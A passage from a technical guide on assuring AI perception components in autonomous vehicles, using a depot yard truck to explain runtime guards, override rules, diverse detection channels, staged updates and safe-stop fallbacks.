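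#### Correcting outputs

Software can also make an output more cautious. Fenn and colleagues discuss a method that enlarges the rectangle around each detected object enough to contain the whole object, with a proof that covers the range of errors measured in development. For the person behind the pallet, the enlarged rectangle might reach the ground again. If it reached 20 centimetres too far, the truck's formula would place a person 10 metres away at 9.3 metres, and the truck would brake slightly early. If the detector misses a person entirely, there is no rectangle to enlarge, so this method cannot replace the lidar stop.

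The central claim of the assurance case would be that the truck doesn't hit a person whom the detector misses. Separate test results for the detector, the checker and the lidar stop do not establish this claim. Bloomfield and colleagues use a "side claim" to justify the step from the parts to the whole. For the truck, the side claim would be that the lidar stop works whatever the detector sends and covers every place where a missed person could be. They also suggest listing the reasons to doubt each claim, such as a guard that sometimes reacts too slowly or a test that left out part of the yard, and answering them one at a time.

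### Authority conflict: rules on who may override whom

A few lines of HALO's code keep one monitor from overwriting a stop ordered by another, a conflict that is easy to overlook. The first monitor sets the car's speed according to race control's flag signal, but it sends the speed only when the flag colour changes. Once a stop order arrives, the speed controller keeps the target speed at zero until five seconds have passed without another stop order.

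For the truck, a workable principle is that many parties may slow it down but few may release it:

| Action | Who or what may start it | Who or what may end it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the speed to 5 km/h | Any monitor, the planner or the remote operator | The planner, after five seconds of valid data |
| Emergency stop | The lidar stop or any person in the yard | A trained person who has checked the truck's path |
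| Change the lidar stop's range | The safety engineer, after a new hazard analysis | The safety engineer |

Under these rules, the planner cannot cancel a lidar stop on the basis of an empty list from the detector. This protection also means that the truck has to wait for someone to arrive whenever plastic sheeting sets off the lidar stop. If that happens twice a day and each wait lasts five minutes, the truck loses ten minutes a day.

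*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) suggests a better way to reduce such stops: designing the normal driving software around the emergency system. Two changes can do this without weakening the lidar stop. The planner can keep a wider distance from parked trailers, so that it sets off the stop less often. For the sheeting, a middle layer can slow the truck early for any unidentified object, so that the lidar stop is rarely needed.

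There are few enough possible conflicts to test them all. The planner, the lidar stop, the monitors and the remote operator form six pairs if the monitors count as one. For each pair, a tester can send conflicting commands in either order or at the same moment, which makes 18 tests. The tester should repeat all 18 after a restart, since handovers and resets often cause problems.

Rules in software do not stop people from relying too much on the new detector. Fenn and colleagues describe how small reductions in safety margins can accumulate in aviation until a system that everyone presumes safe carries much more risk than anyone approved. The depot can guard against this by locking the lidar stop's range and recording every change to it for the assurance case.

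### Interaction between AI components: diverse channels

When one model passes an error to another, the later model must be able to tolerate it. Based on the Oxford pedestrian test, one possible mitigation is to train the truck's movement predictor on paths with realistic tracking errors. The planner can also keep the truck clear of a person's measured position, whatever the forecast is. These measures don't help when two models fail for the same reason. The truck then needs diverse channels, which differ enough in their sensors, training data or methods that one cause is unlikely to affect both.

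Suppose the depot adds a second person detector that uses lidar, and each detector misses one encounter in 1,000. Let p be that rate and β the share of misses with a cause that affects both. The chance that both miss the same person is about:

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If the detectors were fully independent, β would be zero and the probability of both missing a person would be one in a million. With β = 0.05, it is 0.00005 + 0.0000009, or about 5 in 100,000, which is about 50 times as high. In a yard where the truck encounters 200 people a day, both detectors would miss the same person about once every 98 days instead of once in nearly 14 years.

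Almost all of that risk comes from the first term. A third detector with the same weakness would only reduce the total from 5.09 to 5.00 in 100,000, because it would fail along with the others. The depot would do better to look for the shared cause, such as heavy spray, a common power supply or training data collected only in summer.

The effect is smaller for poor detectors. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that two cameras that each find 85 per cent of vehicles have a 2 per cent chance of both missing one. They state that this calculation requires evidence that the cameras' misses are independent. If 5 per cent of the misses shared a cause, the chance would rise only from 2.3 to 2.8 per cent. As developers improve each channel, shared causes account for more of the remaining risk, so a small β that hardly mattered in a prototype can account for most of the risk in the finished product.

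These figures assume that the truck brakes when either detector reports a person, so it also brakes for false alarms from either one. If it braked only when the two agreed, it would miss nearly 2 people in 1,000, which is worse than one detector alone.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that diverse channels usually do better than a single one, but argue that it is not feasible to confirm that the channels fail independently. Some scenes are hard for any system to interpret, and however many unusual cases are collected, more remain. The amount of testing required supports their argument. To show with 95 per cent confidence that both detectors miss the same person less than once in 10,000 encounters, the depot would need about 30,000 encounters without a joint miss, which would take 150 days at 200 a day. To show a rate below one in a million, it would need 3 million encounters, which would take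 41 years.

An assurance case should therefore claim a modest benefit from the second detector and state the value of β that the claim assumes. The supporting evidence would be an analysis of shared causes, tests in the conditions most likely to affect both sensors, and a count of joint misses in operation.

### Change faults: version control and staged release

Version control for the truck has to cover everything that can alter its behaviour, including the model, output code, libraries, camera settings, map and monitor thresholds. The depot should store these as one tested set and prevent the truck from starting with any other combination. If an update causes trouble, the depot can then restore the previous set within minutes. However, after a hardware change, such as a new camera, the old model and settings may no longer be safe to use.

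Confidence thresholds are easy to forget when a model changes. Bloomfield and colleagues note that engineers must set them again after any change to the model. Otherwise, a new detector with slightly higher scores could pass the old check when it should fail.

A staged release limits how many people an unnoticed fault can endanger and keeps the whole fleet from acquiring the same weakness at once. First, the new detector runs on the truck without controlling it, and engineers examine the cases where the old and new lists differ. Next, one truck uses the new version at low speed in a quiet part of the yard, and the other trucks follow later.

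Running two detectors at once takes extra computing power, which may delay the lists, so the engineers need to repeat the timing tests with both running. Staged release is also poor at revealing rare faults. If an update causes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, one truck working for 100 hours has about a 1 per cent chance of having it. Ten trucks working 3,000 hours each would encounter it about three times in the first year. Comparing the outputs of the old and new detectors can reveal more, because it shows differences that have not yet caused trouble.

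Delaying an update that repairs a dangerous fault prolongs the danger. Bloomfield and colleagues advise weighing the risk of an update against the risk of leaving the system as it is. For an urgent repair, the depot could restrict the trucks to 5 km/h while it completes the stages. The assurance case then needs an analysis of what the change affects, the results of the repeated tests, the differences found in each stage, and proof that someone has practised returning to the old version.

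### How much assurance the AI component still needs

Monitors and backup channels are expensive, and engineers hope to recover some of the cost by accepting weaker evidence for the AI component. The Club supports this when the AI channel is paired with a simple safe channel, since the conventional software and the switch can provide much of the safety assurance.

Bloomfield and Rushby make the general case for such designs. Testing alone cannot establish the very low failure rates that dangerous systems require, so engineers also need to understand how a critical component works. They consider this infeasible for learned components. They instead propose checking safety while the system runs, using guards that engineers can build and assure conventionally. For example, if a drone has to stay within a block of airspace, an ordinary navigation system can determine when it is about to leave,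 and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back, however badly the AI flies.

A self-driving car is harder to guard because the guard needs the positions of other people. If it gets them from the AI component, the safety check will leave out anyone the component omits. If the guard has its own learned perception, that needs assurance too, as Bloomfield and Rushby concede. A conventional guard that brakes for anything close ahead avoids this problem, but frequent hard braking would be unacceptable, and forward collisions are only one of the 37 categories in a US accident classification that Bloomfield and Rushby cite.

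Bloomfield and Rushby propose layers of protection, as in a nuclear power station, where a control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and a separate shutdown system acts if both fail. In a car, a second AI system focused on safety could handle most of the first one's mistakes smoothly, so that the conventional emergency guard would rarely have to brake. The safety argument would rest on the guard. The second AI system would only have to keep the guard's interventions tolerably rare, which takes much weaker evidence to show. Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight arrangements, and the four they consider assured overall all include a conventional backup.

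Aviation practice limits the reduction. Aviation functions are assigned a development assurance level from A, the strictest, to E. Fenn and colleagues explain that if the monitor, switch and backup meet level A, the function they protect can drop to level C, but no lower. The monitor must also detect every failure of the function in all operating conditions, and no such failure may disable the monitor. Designers can take credit for the arrangement only once. Separation may prevent a failure from disabling the monitor, but Fenn and colleagues doubt that a learned component can meet the other requirements. In 2023 they found no agreed way to demonstrate an assurance level for such a component.

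Considering each hazard separately can settle much of the dispute. If the truck's detector misses someone standing straight ahead, the lidar stop can act without recognising a person, so weaker evidence for the detector is reasonable. If someone steps in from the side, outside the lidar's coverage, the detector may be the only protection, so the lidar stop doesn't justify weaker evidence. The depot also can't shorten the lidar stop's range because of the new detector and then accept weaker evidence for the detector because of the lidar stop, since the case for each would depend on the other.

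### When stopping is not safe

Many of these mitigations end with the truck standing still. That is usually a good fallback for a slow vehicle on private ground, but a bad one in at least four situations:

- The system cannot stop. An aircraft in flight has to keep working well enough to land.
- The stop itself is dangerous. Harder and colleagues treat locking the racing car's brakes as a last resort, because at high speed the car can lose its grip and spin.
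- The place is dangerous. The yard truck might halt on a railway crossing or in front of a fire engine. Bloomfield and Rushby mention dozens of reports from San Francisco of robotaxis interfering with emergency crews.
- Something is approaching. A forklift driver close behind the truck may not be able to stop in time.

*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2022) reviews how engineers use the usual terms for these requirements. "Fail-safe" commonly means that a system moves to a defined safe state after a fault, and "fail-degraded" that it continues with reduced performance. "Fail-operational" has conflicting meanings. Some publications require the system to continue normally despite the fault, while others require it only to keep enough function to reach a safe state. A purchaser who asks for a fail-operational braking system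 should therefore specify what it must still do after a fault, and for how long.

The engineers can mark the places on the depot's map where the truck must not stop. If the detector fails while the truck is on the railway crossing, the truck continues at 5 km/h to the nearest clear space, with the lidar stop active. If the lidar stop has failed too, no automatic choice is safe, so the truck should not enter the crossing unless the detector and the lidar stop have both just passed a health check and the far side is clear. After a collision, the truck has to stay where it is, even on the crossing, until someone has looked underneath, so the depot needs a way to halt the trains.

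The stop also has to work when part of the software has failed, so HALO has a sequence of methods. Normally a dedicated program asks the speed controller to bring the car to a gradual stop. If that program has crashed, the health monitor sends the controller a target speed of zero. If the controller has crashed, the monitor sends a moderate brake command directly to the program that operates the brakes. If that program has crashed as well, the only method left is to shut off the engine. The program for gradual stops also watches the health monitor's heartbeat. Harder and colleagues acknowledge that the design otherwise assumes the monitors work, so the truck's engineers should disable each one during testing and check that the next method takes over.

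### Comparing the mitigations

| Category | Mitigation | Main cost | What it leaves uncovered | Evidence for the assurance case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning mismatch | Interface contract that software checks, and a running comparison with another sensor | Time to agree on definitions; stops after mismatched updates | Wrong labels, if the other sensor shares the error | Record approved by both teams; measured positions; tests with altered fields |
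| Timing fault | Capture times, deadlines and heartbeats | Synchronised clocks; stops for brief delays | Wrong data that arrive on time | Longest delay under load; clock differences; response to stopped programs |
| Unsupported input | Sensor health checks and detection of unfamiliar data | Extra sensors and computing; false alarms | Difficult inputs that look ordinary | Detection rate, speed and false alarms for each excluded condition |
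| Unhandled wrong output | Output checks and a simple safe channel | Slower trips; 3.6 false alarms an hour in the example | Errors that look plausible, in places the safe channel does not cover | Tests with missed people; proof that the safe channel works whatever the AI sends |
| Authority conflict | Written rules on who may override whom, and locked safety settings | Waiting for a person to release the truck | People who come to rely too much on the AI | Tests of every pair of conflicting commands; history of safety settings |
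| Interaction between AI components | Diverse channels, and training on realistic errors | A second detector; more disagreements | Causes that affect every channel | Analysis of shared causes; a stated β; count of joint misses |
| Change fault | Version control, staged release and a way back | Delayed updates; two versions running at once | Rare faults that appear after the last stage | Analysis of what changed; repeated tests; a practised return to the old version |
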